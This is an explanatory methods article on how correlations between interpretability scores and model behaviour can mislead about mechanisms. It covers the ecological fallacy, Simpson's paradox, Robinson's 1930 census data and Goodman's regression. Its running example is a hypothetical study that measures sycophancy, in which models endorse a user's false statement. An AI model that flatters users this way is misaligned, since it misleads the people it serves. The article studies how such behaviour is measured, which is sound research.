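# What between-model correlations of internal features and behaviour can and cannot show about mechanisms

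## What is being correlated, and the four claims drawn from it

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside an AI model between its input and its output. Much of it examines one model at a time, but some studies compare several. They measure how strongly a concept, such as deception or deference to the user, appears in each model's internal activity, and how often the model behaves in a related way. The two measures correlate if models with more of one tend to have more of the other. Such a correlation often supports only something weaker than a claim about mechanism (what inside a model produces the behaviour), though readers easily take it as evidence for one. Judging what it supports requires knowing where the numbers come from, what each point on the scatter plot represents, and which claim the correlation is meant to support.

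### From activations to a representation score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. Researchers often read activations from the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes as a shared channel. The components of each layer read from the stream and add their output to it, so at any depth it holds the initial encoding of the text plus everything added so far.

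A list of *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space that researchers take to represent a concept. The assumption that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Where it holds, the projection **v**·**h** of the activations **h** onto a direction **v** of length one roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. A number like this is called a representation score.

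One common way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had a language model write pairs of stories that share a setup and differ in one respect, such as whether a character earnestly pursues a goal or games the reward for reaching it. They ran the model under study on 1,000 stories of each sort, averaged the activations over each story's tokens (leaving out the first 50), and took the difference between the two sorts' averages as the direction. They score a new text by the cosine of the angle between **h** and **v**, which ignores the lengths of both vectors. When they look at many concepts together, they also standardise each score against a reference set of texts. Using another layer, the last token only, or the raw projection would have given different numbers.

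A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. Researchers label a set of texts, for example as true or false, and fit weights **w** and a constant *b* so that **w**·**h** + *b* is high for one label and low for the other. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) calls a concept linearly decodable at a layer if the probe can predict the label from that layer. The representation score is the probe's output or the probability computed from it. The weights are also a direction, which the fitting procedure chose to separate the labels.

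A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a very large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time: **h** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + …, with nearly every *z* at zero for any given token. Each dictionary entry is called a feature. Researchers name a feature only after training, by reading the texts on which its *z* is large, and that *z* becomes the score. These scores are fairly easy to get because researchers have published ready-made autoencoders for several open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B among them. But an ordinary autoencoder covers one location in one model, so anyone comparing two models has to decide which feature in the first corresponds to which in the second.

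Some scores have only one value per model. For example, a researcher might find the directions for deference and for honesty inside a model and compute the cosine between them. The cosine has no value for a particular prompt, so researchers can't test whether the behaviour is more likely on prompts where it is higher.

Whatever the method, the score measures one candidate for how the model represents the concept. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that works for refusal (declining to answer) may not capture the model's whole representation of it, because there may be other structures that nobody has found.

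### Scoring the behaviour

The simplest behavioural score records a yes or no, such as whether the model refused or repeated the user's mistake. Averaging these answers over many prompts gives a rate. Other tasks ask the model for numbers. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) study how earlier gains and losses affect risk-taking. They ask the model for two integers, a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference between 1 and 5. Free-text answers need a grader, which is now usually another language model. Scherbakov and colleagues use one that gives each answer 0 to 2 points for expressing the concept and grades relevance and fluency separately.

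Scoring loses some data. An answer that does not follow the requested format has no wager to record, so Walsh and Barkett analyse only the responses they can parse. If some models break the format more often than others, their averages are based on different selections of prompts, and comparisons between models also reflect that difference.

### Models by conditions by prompts

The rest of this section uses an invented study of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers take twelve open models and write 200 prompts, in each of which the user states something false. They run every prompt on every model under four conditions, which are settings that apply to many prompts at once. Here, the conditions are four system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. For every answer, the researchers record a deference score from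 the activations and whether the model endorsed the error. This gives 12 × 4 × 200 = 9,600 observations in a three-way table of models, conditions and prompts.

Psychologists have long had a picture for this. Boker and Martin (2018), in *A Conversation between Theory, Methods, and Data*, recall Cattell's "data box" of 1966, whose three sides are persons, variables and time. A researcher usually analyses one slice of the box, and different slices answer different questions. The sycophancy table offers at least these:

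| Each point stands for | Number of points | Name of the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, whatever model and condition it came from | 9,600 | Pooled |
| One model, averaged over all conditions and prompts | 12 | Between-model |
| One prompt, inside a single model under one condition | 200 | Within-model |
| One model under one condition, averaged over prompts | 48 | No settled name; mixes differences between models with effects of the system prompt |
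| One prompt, averaged over models and conditions | 200 | No settled name; shows which prompts draw out both score and behaviour |

A report that "deference correlates with sycophancy at 0.6" could refer to any of these rows. An exact formula relates the pooled, between-model and within-model figures, but they can still differ in size and even in sign.

Real tables are often incomplete. Walsh and Barkett collected 54,450 rows of behavioural data across eleven conditions and several models, but they recorded activations in only one model, Gemma 3 4B. Their data can be used to relate score to behaviour across prompts within Gemma, but a between-model correlation would also need activations from the other models.

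### Fast typists and hurried typists

The difference between levels is easier to see in people. The standard example comes from a 2012 chapter by the methodologist Ellen Hamaker, which *Individuals are not small groups, II* (Kurz, 2019) quotes at length. In a large group of people, the faster typists will probably have a lower percentage of typos, because practice makes people both quick and accurate. But when any one of them types faster than usual, their percentage of typos goes up.

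Both statements are true of the same people and the same two variables. Kurz illustrated this by simulating 50 typists on 50 occasions each. On a single occasion, the correlation between speed and typos across typists was about −0.7. Within individual typists, the correlations clustered around +0.3.

Anyone who concludes from the group result that a given person will make fewer mistakes by speeding up has committed an ecological fallacy. Ecological inference means reasoning from data on groups to relationships among individuals, and it becomes a fallacy when nothing justifies the step. According to *Ecological fallacy* (Hamaker and Hoekstra, 2025), one sign of the fallacy is that researchers obtain a result in the plural and explain it in the singular. For example, a finding about "adolescents who argue with their mothers" becomes a story about an adolescent and the mother. In AI research,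 "models with stronger deference representations are more sycophantic" can easily become "when a model represents deference, it gives in to the user", but the second claim needs evidence that the first does not provide.

Boker and Martin also ask, from an educator's point of view, whether training can make a typist both faster and more accurate. In their simulated example it does, over 100 sessions, although within any ten consecutive sessions typing faster still reduces accuracy. The closest counterpart in AI is following a single model through its training, which is a different comparison from looking at how a finished model answers different prompts.

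### The four claims

People draw at least four claims from a correlation between a representation score and a behaviour.

- The prediction claim: a new model with a higher score will show more of the behaviour.
- The within-model claim: in one model, the behaviour is more likely on prompts where the score is higher.
- The intervention claim: changing the representation in one model changes that model's behaviour.
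- The difference claim: models differ in the behaviour because they differ in the representation.

The prediction and within-model claims are about association, so they can hold even if the representation has no effect on behaviour. The other two claims are causal, and decoding a concept from activations does not establish them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) stresses that information a probe can read out need not be responsible for what the model does. Walsh and Barkett's design therefore has separate stages for behaviour, reading the representation and steering. Steering means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs.

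In typing, only the prediction claim holds. A stranger's speed is a fair guide to their accuracy, because faster typists tend to make fewer errors. But the same person tends to make more errors when typing faster. Intervening on speed also increases errors. *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* describes the intervention as forcing people to type faster, which produces more errors. Speed also doesn't explain why fast typists are accurate, since typing ability accounts for both their speed and their accuracy.

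The same thing can happen in the sycophancy study. Suppose the developers trained their models on human approval ratings for different lengths of time, and longer training raised both the deference score and the rate of endorsed errors, but by separate routes. A thirteenth model built similarly and with a high score would then probably be sycophantic. But suppose also that within each model, the score only tracks how politely the user writes, which doesn't affect whether the model endorses the error, and that nothing later in the network uses the direction. Removing the direction would then not change any model's answers or the differences between models.

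Under a different set of facts, only the within-model claim is true. In each of the twelve models, a user who sounds distressed raises the deference score and, through other parts of the network, also raises the chance that the model endorses the error. Prompts with higher scores therefore get more sycophantic responses in every model. But the models' average scores depend on details of architecture unrelated to how sycophantic each model is overall, so the twelve averages don't correlate with overall sycophancy and can't help predict it in a thirteenth model. The direction still has no effect on anything downstream, so both causal claims are false too.

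The intervention claim could hold even if the other claims fail. Suppose the direction affects later layers only when the score exceeds a threshold that no ordinary prompt reaches in any of the models. Steering past that threshold makes a model sycophantic. On ordinary prompts, the score varies below the threshold without effect, and differences in sycophancy between prompts and between models have other sources. A successful steering experiment is therefore compatible with no correlation in the unaltered models.

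The difference claim is the hardest to isolate from the others, and this example is contrived. Suppose that some models already had a strong deference direction before fine-tuning (the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant), and that this caused them to become sycophantic during fine-tuning. Suppose also that their sycophancy then depended on other circuitry. The twelve models do differ in sycophancy because they differ in the representation, but the representation affected sycophancy only during fine-tuning. Editing the direction in a finished model therefore does not change its sycophancy, and the score does not track the behaviour from prompt to prompt. The prediction claim also fails if developers have since adopted a training recipe that penalises endorsing errors, because a new model will then show little sycophancy whatever its score.

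Some readers will reasonably take "because they differ in the representation" to refer to the representation as it now operates in the finished models. On that reading, the difference claim requires the intervention claim. If one model is less sycophantic than another because its deference representation is now weaker, then raising that representation to the other model's level should close some of the gap. The intervention claim still does not require the difference claim, because changing the representation can change sycophancy in every model even if the representation is equally strong in all of them and so explains none of the differences between them.

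### Why AI models are an unusual case

Researchers developed ecological inference for data they could not improve. With only county vote totals from a secret ballot, a researcher cannot find out how each citizen voted, let alone rerun the election with one citizen's opinions changed.

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so a researcher can run the same model on every prompt in a study and record the score and the behaviour each time. Because the weights are fixed, earlier prompts don't affect later results, provided each prompt starts a fresh conversation. The researcher can also change the activations directly and see what happens to the answer. Researchers who rely on per-model averages to settle a within-model question about open models therefore usually do so by choice.

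Closed models, which companies offer only through their own interfaces, are closer to the census. Outsiders can collect the models' answers but cannot read their activations. They get internal measurements only if the developer releases them, often as a single average for the whole model. A between-model correlation may then be the only evidence an outsider can compute.

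## How pooled, between-model and within-model correlations relate

If we use only one of the sycophancy study's four system prompts, we have 2,400 observations, one for each of 200 prompts on each of twelve models. From these we can compute a pooled, a between-model and a within-model correlation, which are related by an exact equation. The equation shows how the three can differ so much, and why we can't calculate one from another without further information.

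### Splitting every score in two

Call the deference score x and the behaviour y. An answer's score can lie above the overall average because the model scores high in general, or because this prompt draws a higher score than the model usually gives. For prompt i on model j,

xᵢⱼ − x̄ = (x̄ⱼ − x̄) + (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)

where x̄ⱼ is the average for model j and x̄ is the average over all 2,400 observations. The behaviour splits in the same way.

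The covariance of x and y is the average product of their deviations from the overall averages. Multiplying the two splits gives four products for each observation, and two of these mix a model's deviation in one variable with a prompt's deviation in the other. The mixed products add up to zero. Inside any one model, x̄ⱼ − x̄ is a constant, and the terms yᵢⱼ − ȳⱼ cancel out, as deviations from an average always do. That leaves

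total covariance = between-model covariance + within-model covariance.

Variances split the same way, since a variance is a variable's covariance with itself. *Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation* (2026) includes a proof that the split is exact even when groups differ in size, so it remains exact if some models answered fewer prompts than others.

Now write η² (eta squared) for the share of a variable's variance that lies between models. If η² is 0.9, the models' averages account for nine tenths of the variation, and differences among prompts inside models account for the rest. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. Dividing the equation above by the overall standard deviations of x and y gives

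r_pooled = ηx·ηy·r_between + √(1 − ηx²)·√(1 − ηy²)·r_within

The pooled correlation is a weighted sum of the between-model and within-model correlations, and the weights depend on how much of each variable's variation lies between models. R Documentation's *Covariance Theorem Decomposition of Bivariate Two-Level Correlation* describes a function, `waba`, that computes the components of this sum from raw data.

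If models answered different numbers of prompts, r_between must weight each model by the number it answered. r_within is a single figure computed from all the models' deviations together. It can be zero because score and behaviour are unrelated in every model, or because they are positively correlated in six models and negatively correlated in the other six.

### Nine observations

A small example has three models with three prompts each. The models average 2, 5 and 8 on both the score and the behaviour. Within each model, the score deviates from the model's average by −1, 0 and +1 across the three prompts, while the behaviour deviates by +1, 0 and −1.

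| Model | Average on both variables | Observations (score, behaviour) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) |
| B | 5 | (4, 6), (5, 5), (6, 4) |
| C | 8 | (7, 9), (8, 8), (9, 7) |

The three pairs of averages lie on a rising line, so the between-model correlation is +1. Inside every model the points lie on a falling line, so the within-model correlation is −1. To find η², add up squared deviations. The models' averages lie 3 below, at and 3 above the overall average of 5, which over three prompts each gives 3 × (9 + 0 + 9) = 54. Deviations inside models give 3 × (1 + 0 + 1) = 6. The share between models is 54/60, or 0.9, for both variables, and the pooled correlation is

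0.9 × (+1) + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

Model B shows less of the behaviour on the prompt where its score is 6 (behaviour 4) than on the prompt where its score is 4 (behaviour 6). Someone who plotted all nine points without labelling the models would see a strong upward trend and might expect the opposite.

Moving the models' averages closer together, to 4, 5 and 6, lowers η² to 0.5. The between-model correlation is still +1 and the within-model correlation is still −1, but the pooled correlation is zero. Leaving the averages at 2, 5 and 8 and making the prompts three times as varied has the same effect. So a pooled correlation depends on which models and prompts the researchers chose, even when the relationships at both levels stay fixed. Adding a few very unusual models can change the pooled correlation a great deal.

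The pooled correlation can also be weaker than both the between-model and within-model correlations, because the two weights add up to one only when the between-model share of variance is the same for the score and the behaviour. If that share is 90% for the score but 10% for the behaviour, each weight is 0.3. The pooled correlation would then be only 0.6, even if the other two correlations were both +1.

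The extreme case is a score with a single value per model, such as the cosine between two directions. All of its variance lies between models, so the within-model weight is zero and the pooled correlation is ηy·r_between. Repeating each model's cosine for all 200 of its answers gives 2,400 rows, but the same formula still applies.

The nine points are an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data vanishes or reverses inside every subgroup. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) lists two relatives of it: Yule's association paradox, where the aggregate has an association but the subgroups have none, and the amalgamation paradox, where the aggregate association is stronger, or weaker, than in every subgroup. Simpson's paradox compares pooled data with subgroups, whereas the ecological fallacy starts from group averages. In the nine-point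 example, either the pooled trend or the group averages could mislead a careless reader.

### Robinson and the 1930 census

The equation is an old one. In 1950 the sociologist W. S. Robinson published it in a different arrangement, to show his colleagues that they were misusing correlations between areas. As Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, observed, studies of crime, voting and birth rates correlated the percentages for tracts, counties or states when their authors really wanted to know about people. He called a correlation between group figures an ecological correlation and wrote it as

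r_ecological = k₁·r − k₂·r_within

with k₁ = 1/(ηx·ηy) and k₂ = √(1 − ηx²)·√(1 − ηy²)/(ηx·ηy). Multiply through by ηx·ηy, move the within-group term to the other side, and the result is the equation above. What Robinson calls the individual correlation, r, is the pooled one: it covers everybody in the country and ignores where they live. He left out the derivation to save space and offered to post it to anyone who sent him a stamped, self-addressed envelope.

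His best-known example concerns birthplace and illiteracy among Americans aged ten and over in 1930. By his figures, about 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, against 3.1% of people born in the United States. Across individuals, the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was 0.118. But across the 48 states, the percentage foreign-born and the percentage illiterate correlated at −0.526, and across the Census Bureau's nine geographic divisions they correlated at −0.619.

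Foreign-born people were more often illiterate, but they were concentrated in parts of the country where illiteracy was low. The equation also implies that the correlation within states, which is not among these three figures, must be positive, because the between-state term is negative and the total is positive.

In Robinson's other example, the correlations have the same sign but very different sizes. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across divisions. Robinson prints the underlying counts for four of the nine divisions (New England, the Middle Atlantic, the East North Central and the Pacific), and the correlation calculated from those counts is less than 0.04 in each. Race was therefore almost unrelated to illiteracy among individuals within these four divisions, even though the averages for all nine divisions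 lay close to a straight line.

Robinson concluded that ecological correlations cannot stand in for individual ones, and that in practice the two are almost certainly unequal. The equation allows equality only if the average correlation inside areas is at least as large as the correlation in the whole population, and he held that all available evidence was against this. His algebra applies to any grouped data. The evidence he had in mind was about people in places, and language models don't always follow it, as some of the cases below show. (Later replies to him look for conditions under which group averages still reveal something about individuals.)

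The psychologist E. L. Thorndike had seen the problem before him, and in the title of a 1939 article called the inference from groups to individuals a fallacy. Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer point to this article in a passage that the blog post *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011) reproduces.

### Why averages correlate more strongly

In both census examples, the ecological correlation grew in size when nine divisions replaced 48 states. Robinson explained this by two opposing effects of merging small areas into large ones. Larger areas are more mixed, so the correlation inside them tends to rise, which lowers the ecological correlation. But merging also reduces the share of variance that lies between areas, which raises the ecological correlation. He found that the second effect is usually considerably stronger.

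The reason is easiest to see when both variables have the same share η². The equation then becomes

r_between = r_within + (r_pooled − r_within)/η²

The formula divides any gap between the pooled and within-model correlations by η², the between-model share of variance, so a small η² magnifies the gap. For example, if the pooled correlation is 0.15, the within-model correlation is 0.12 and η² is 5%, the between-model correlation is 0.12 + 0.03/0.05 = 0.72. A relationship that is barely visible from answer to answer can therefore look strong on a plot of model averages, even when the arithmetic is correct.

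Averaging over prompts has this effect even if there is no relationship inside models. Suppose the models' underlying levels of deference and sycophancy are perfectly correlated and account for 5% of the variance in each measure, and the rest is unrelated noise that varies from prompt to prompt. The expected correlation between models is about 0.05 with one prompt per model, 0.34 with ten and 0.91 with 200, because averaging reduces the noise but preserves the models' levels. The pooled correlation stays near 0.05 however many prompts are used.

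The higher figure is a valid description of the models' general levels, and more prompts make it more accurate. *Religiosity and teen birth rate in the United States*, which reports a strong correlation across states, includes the textbook warning that correlations based on averages are usually too high when applied to individuals. The paper adds that its result would not justify the claim that religious teenagers get pregnant more often. Likewise, a between-model correlation of 0.91 does not show how well the deference score would identify the particular answers in which a model gives in.

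The number of prompts also affects η². With few prompts, some of the spread among the models' averages is noise that has not averaged out. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between models. According to *Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation*, if every model answers n prompts, the observed share, η², exceeds the ICC by (1 − ICC)/n. In the imaginary study the ICC is 0.05, so the observed share with ten prompts per model is 0.145, nearly three times as large. The pooling equation is exact for the observed shares and observed averages. *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations* (2024) derives a version for the underlying levels, which uses the ICCs and assumes that groups' true means are independent of the deviations inside them and that every group has the same pattern of internal variation.

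Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a real example of the effect inside single language models in *Adversarial Concept Search*. They study two-step questions such as "When was the author of *1984* born?", and keep only those where the model can answer each step separately. They hypothesise that a model is more likely to fail at the combined question if its activations for the two steps point in similar directions, because the two concepts then interfere. Their interference score is essentially the absolute cosine between the two sets of activations, so they can compute it without asking the combined question.

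Across individual questions, interference and correctness correlate at −0.210 in Llama-3.2-3B. When Lu and colleagues sort the questions by interference, divide them into bins and average the accuracy in each bin, the correlation across bins exceeds 0.85 in size. The correlation rises in size from 0.146 to about 0.90 in OLMo-7B, and from 0.207 to about 0.91 in Qwen2.5-14B. The bins are the groups here. Since the questions in a bin have similar interference scores, nearly all the variance in x lies between bins, and the correlation across questions is roughly ηy times the correlation across bins. Solving for ηy² shows that the bins account for only about 3% to 6% of the variance in whether the model answers correctly. Interference helps to rank questions by difficulty, but it explains little of the variation in correctness from one question to the next.

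### Networks of different depth

In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) re-analysed about 150 image classifiers and found a sign reversal. The classifiers came from a 2020 machine-learning contest to find a number, computed from a trained network, that predicts how accurately the network handles new data.

Ninety-six networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 54 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The organisers had sorted them into series. Networks in a series all have the same number of layers and differ mainly in training settings, such as how many images the network processes at a time and how strongly the training penalises large weights.

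Martin and Mahoney compared a scale metric and a shape metric, both computed from a network's weights alone. For each layer's weight matrix **W**, they took the eigenvalues of **W**ᵀ**W**, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The scale metric is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, averaged over layers. For the shape metric, they fitted a power law, λ^(−α), to the upper tail of the eigenvalues and averaged the exponent α over layers. Traditional learning theory suggests that networks with a smaller scale should do better on new data, and a theory Martin and Mahoney had developed suggests the same for a smaller α.

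For the SVHN networks, they found these rank correlations with test accuracy (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to +1):

| Series | Layers | Scale and accuracy | Shape and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2xx | 13 | 0.01 | −0.74 |
| 6xx | 7 | 0.36 | −0.25 |
| 9xx | 10 | 0.47 | −0.87 |
| 10xx | 10 | 0.60 | −0.67 |
| All series pooled | 7 to 13 | downward trend | upward trend |

Both metrics' correlations with accuracy change sign when the series are pooled. Among networks of equal depth, a larger scale tends to go with better accuracy, but in the pooled data it goes with worse accuracy. The pattern for α is the reverse. The pooled data therefore favour the traditional theory, while the separate series favour the authors' own.

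The reversal did not appear among the CIFAR-10 networks, where the pooled trends had the same signs as the trends within series. In these networks, τ ranged from 0.41 to 0.73 for scale and from −0.10 to −0.55 for shape. Martin and Mahoney call the scale fits for SVHN series 2xx and CIFAR-10 series 6xx quite poor. They treat SVHN series 6xx as a possible exception to the paradox and attribute this to overtraining, although series 9xx shows the clearest overtraining in their comparison of training and test accuracy. τ is only 0.01 in SVHN series 2xx, so just three series clearly show the reversal for scale. The pooled trend is based on only three different depths.

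Martin and Mahoney answer that both trends are often right, depending on what one wants to know. Scale may be useful for comparing networks of different depths, and shape for comparing training settings at a given depth. They also tried a combined metric that multiplies α by the log of the largest eigenvalue in each layer. This removes the reversal for the SVHN networks but is nearly useless for the CIFAR-10 networks, where τ is close to zero in five of the six series. The combined metric therefore seems to fix the problem for one dataset rather than in general.

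Each point in this study is a whole network, so all of these correlations are between-model. A between-model correlation can also be a pooled correlation if the models fall into groups. Averaging over prompts does not remove differences in depth between the models.

### Relations that pooling hides

Pooling can also make a real relationship look weak or absent. Researchers may then drop the measurement, whereas a misleading pooled trend would at least get their attention.

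Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, trained each of three multilingual models to find names of people, places and organisations in one African language and tested it in another, for 132 ordered pairs of languages. They also measured the cosine gap, which is how much more similar a model's representations are for translations of the same sentence than for sentence pairs in general. The cosine gap correlated positively with test performance within each model (0.60, 0.37 and 0.51), but the correlation pooled over all 396 observations was −0.18.

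The averages explain why. AfriBERTa had the largest mean cosine gap (0.035) and the worst mean performance (0.35). The other two models had much smaller gaps, 0.010 and 0.004, and performed better, at 0.55 and 0.52. Three points are too few to say anything about models in general, but these three correlate at about −0.95, and that was enough to outweigh a positive relationship in every model. It is also the opposite of what Robinson thought usual, since the correlations inside the groups are much larger than the pooled one. (These are rank correlations. The equation is exact only for ordinary ones, so here it is a guide to what happened and won't reproduce the figures.)

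Lu and colleagues found a milder case with languages as the groups, all inside one model. They asked Llama-3.2-3B for facts in ten languages, sorted the facts into 20 topics such as national capitals, and measured interference between the model's representation of each topic in English and its representation of the target language. The prediction was again that more interference means lower accuracy. When they pooled all the language–topic pairs, the relationship was only weakly negative. Within languages it was often much stronger:

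| Language | Correlation across topics | Language | Correlation across topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −0.68 | French | −0.34 |
| Korean | −0.51 | Japanese | −0.26 |
| Hungarian | −0.50 | Russian | −0.07 |
| Dutch | −0.48 | Chinese | −0.06 |
| Spanish | −0.45 | Vietnamese | +0.11 |

Lu and colleagues describe the within-language relationship as consistently negative, but the correlation is positive for Vietnamese and close to zero for Russian and Chinese. With 20 topics per language, only the five strongest correlations are statistically significant at the 5% level. Still, the average correlation is about −0.32, and a researcher who looked only at the pooled plot would have underrated the measure.

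Their explanation is that languages differ in how hard they are for the model, for instance because some have far more training text. The equation shows that such differences can weaken the pooled correlation even without an opposing trend between languages. If languages differ a lot in accuracy but hardly at all in average interference, ηx is near zero and the pooled correlation is about √(1 − ηy²) times the within-language one. If languages with more interference had also been easier, the pooled correlation would have shrunk further or changed sign.

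For the two-step questions, the correlation changed from +0.178 to −0.210 when Lu and colleagues centred the activations. They had noticed that activations cluster by prompt type and topic, so they subtracted each cluster's average before computing any angles. Pairs of clusters differed in their typical interference and accuracy, so pooling them hid a negative relationship within the pairs, which they call a Simpson's-paradox effect. Centring corrected for this but also changed the angles, so −0.210 is the correlation for a new score, not the old score's correlation with the group differences removed.

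Pooling can exaggerate one correlation and hide another in the same dataset. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, used 9,000 test examples in 15 African languages to study whether a small model's activations could reveal which examples would benefit from a larger model. Angular dispersion measures how widely the activations for an example's tokens spread out in direction. At one layer, 76% of its variance lay between languages, and its correlation with the benefit fell from 0.296 pooled to 0.061 within languages. Effective rank is roughly the number of dimensions the activations use. Only 4% of its variance lay between languages, and its correlation went from −0.009 pooled to −0.127 within languages. A researcher who looked only at the pooled correlations would have kept angular dispersion and discarded effective rank, even though effective rank had the stronger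 correlation within languages.

The result for effective rank is more extreme than the equation allows for ordinary correlations. The benefit had a between-language share of 12.6%. Given that share and the one for effective rank, a within-language correlation of −0.127 would give a pooled correlation of about −0.045 or lower, whatever the languages' averages were. Some of the masking must therefore come from the method, which uses rank correlations and adjusts for the small model's confidence and the length of the text.

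Ogunade recommends reporting η² next to any pooled correlation across languages, and the same advice makes sense for correlations across models. A high η² warns that pooling may have inflated the correlation, but it doesn't measure by how much. Ogunade tested whether measurements with a higher η² are more inflated by pooling, using 27 measurements from three models. The correlation was 0.415, but the 95% interval ran from −0.031 to 0.737 and nearly all of the pattern came from one model. The equation gives a reason to expect that the score's η² alone won't reliably predict the inflation, which also depends on the behaviour's own η² and on the correlation between the group averages, which can have either sign.

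## What per-model averages alone reveal about behaviour within a model

Suppose the developers of several closed models publish only two figures for each model: how often a deference feature was active on a set of prompts, and how often the model endorsed the user's error. Outsiders can't tell how often both happened on the same prompt. Similarly, a political scientist may know what share of a precinct's voters are Hispanic and what share of the votes a candidate won, but not how the Hispanic voters voted. Social scientists have worked on the voting problem for more than seventy years, and their methods apply to models with little change.

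For one model, let X be the share of prompts on which the feature is active and Y the share on which the behaviour occurs. Let p₁ be the rate of the behaviour on active prompts and p₀ the rate on inactive ones. (A score that varies continuously first needs a cut-off between active and inactive.) Then

Y = X·p₁ + (1 − X)·p₀

*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) calls this the accounting identity. It holds exactly, whatever the feature does. But each model gives one equation with two unknown rates, so 12 models give 12 equations with 24 unknowns.

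### What the arithmetic rules out

In 1953 Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis pointed out that the identity still restricts the unknown rates, because no rate can fall below 0 or rise above 100%. For example, a model might answer 200 prompts, with the feature active on 90% of them (180) and the behaviour present on 80% (160). If the model shows the behaviour on all 20 inactive prompts, it must also show it on 140 active ones, a rate of 78%. If it shows the behaviour on no inactive prompts, it must show it on 160 active ones, a rate of 89%. The rate on active prompts must therefore lie between 78% and 89%, while the rate on inactive prompts could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

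In general,

max(0, (Y − (1 − X))/X) ≤ p₁ ≤ min(1, Y/X)

and exchanging X and 1 − X gives the limits for p₀. A model with the feature active on 60% of prompts and the behaviour on 30% has much looser limits on p₁:

| | Active 90%, behaviour 80% | Active 60%, behaviour 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Rate on active prompts (p₁) | 78% to 89% | 0 to 50% |
| Rate on inactive prompts (p₀) | 0 to 100% | 0 to 75% |
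| Difference (p₁ − p₀) | −22 to +89 points | −75 to +50 points |

The within-model claim concerns the difference in the bottom row, and the bounds can never determine even its sign. Setting p₁ and p₀ both equal to Y always satisfies the identity, so one model's two averages are always compatible with a feature that makes no difference to its behaviour. The range for p₁ in the left column is narrow because the feature is active on nearly every prompt, which keeps the rate on active prompts close to the overall rate whether or not the feature affects behaviour.

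Bounds are better at ruling out claims about several models at once. The two models in the table cannot have the same p₁, because it is at least 78% in one and at most 50% in the other. Averages alone can therefore disprove the claim that models behave alike whenever the feature is active.

### Goodman's regression

In the same year, the statistician Leo Goodman proposed a way to get single estimates instead of ranges. It assumes that p₁ and p₀ are the same in every group. The identity then becomes

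Y = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀)·X

which is a straight line across the groups. A researcher fits the line to the groups' averages and reads off its height at X = 0 as the rate for inactive prompts, and its height at X = 1 as the rate for active ones. If twelve models lie along Y = 0.10 + 0.50X, the estimates are 10% and 60%.

Goodman's method assumes that the rates are the same in every group. It also works if the rates vary, provided they have no systematic relationship with X or with group size. Kuriwaki and McCartan compare this weaker assumption to the randomisation in an experiment. It would hold if something like a lottery had decided how often each model's feature is active, regardless of how the model behaves on either kind of prompt. Goodman warned against using his method when the assumption is doubtful, but many later researchers used it anyway. King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological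 Inference Problem*, suggests that the technique should be called "Goodman's regression when Goodman's assumptions are not met."

Very different behaviour within models can produce the same line. The four models below lie exactly on Y = 0.10 + 0.50X and are shown with three possible accounts of what happens inside them. Each pair of figures gives the rate on active prompts, then the rate on inactive prompts.

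| Feature active | Behaviour overall | Feature raises the behaviour | Feature irrelevant | Feature lowers the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 60%, 10% | 20%, 20% | 12%, 22% |
| 40% | 30% | 60%, 10% | 30%, 30% | 24%, 34% |
| 60% | 40% | 60%, 10% | 40%, 40% | 36%, 46% |
| 80% | 50% | 60%, 10% | 50%, 50% | 48%, 58% |

All three accounts reproduce both published averages for every model. If the feature is irrelevant, each model has its own general level of the behaviour, and models with higher levels also have the feature active more often. Longer training on approval ratings could raise both. In the right-hand column, the feature makes the behaviour ten points less likely in every model, yet the line through the model averages still slopes upwards.

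More models would not help, since any number of them could lie on this line under all three accounts. King shows why with algebra. If p₁ and p₀ can each vary linearly with X, there are four unknown coefficients, two intercepts and two slopes. Substituting them into the accounting identity gives a quadratic in X, which has only three coefficients, so a regression can't recover all four unknowns.

### The Los Angeles case

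This problem came up in court in 1989, in a voting-rights suit over the district boundaries of Los Angeles County. The plaintiffs had to show that Hispanic and other voters supported different candidates, and their experts used Goodman's regression. Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1990), who had consulted for the County's law firm, argued against this method in *Ecological regression and voting rights*. They proposed an alternative, the neighbourhood model, which assumes no systematic difference between how Hispanic and other residents of the same precinct vote. This model corresponds to the "feature irrelevant" column of the table above.

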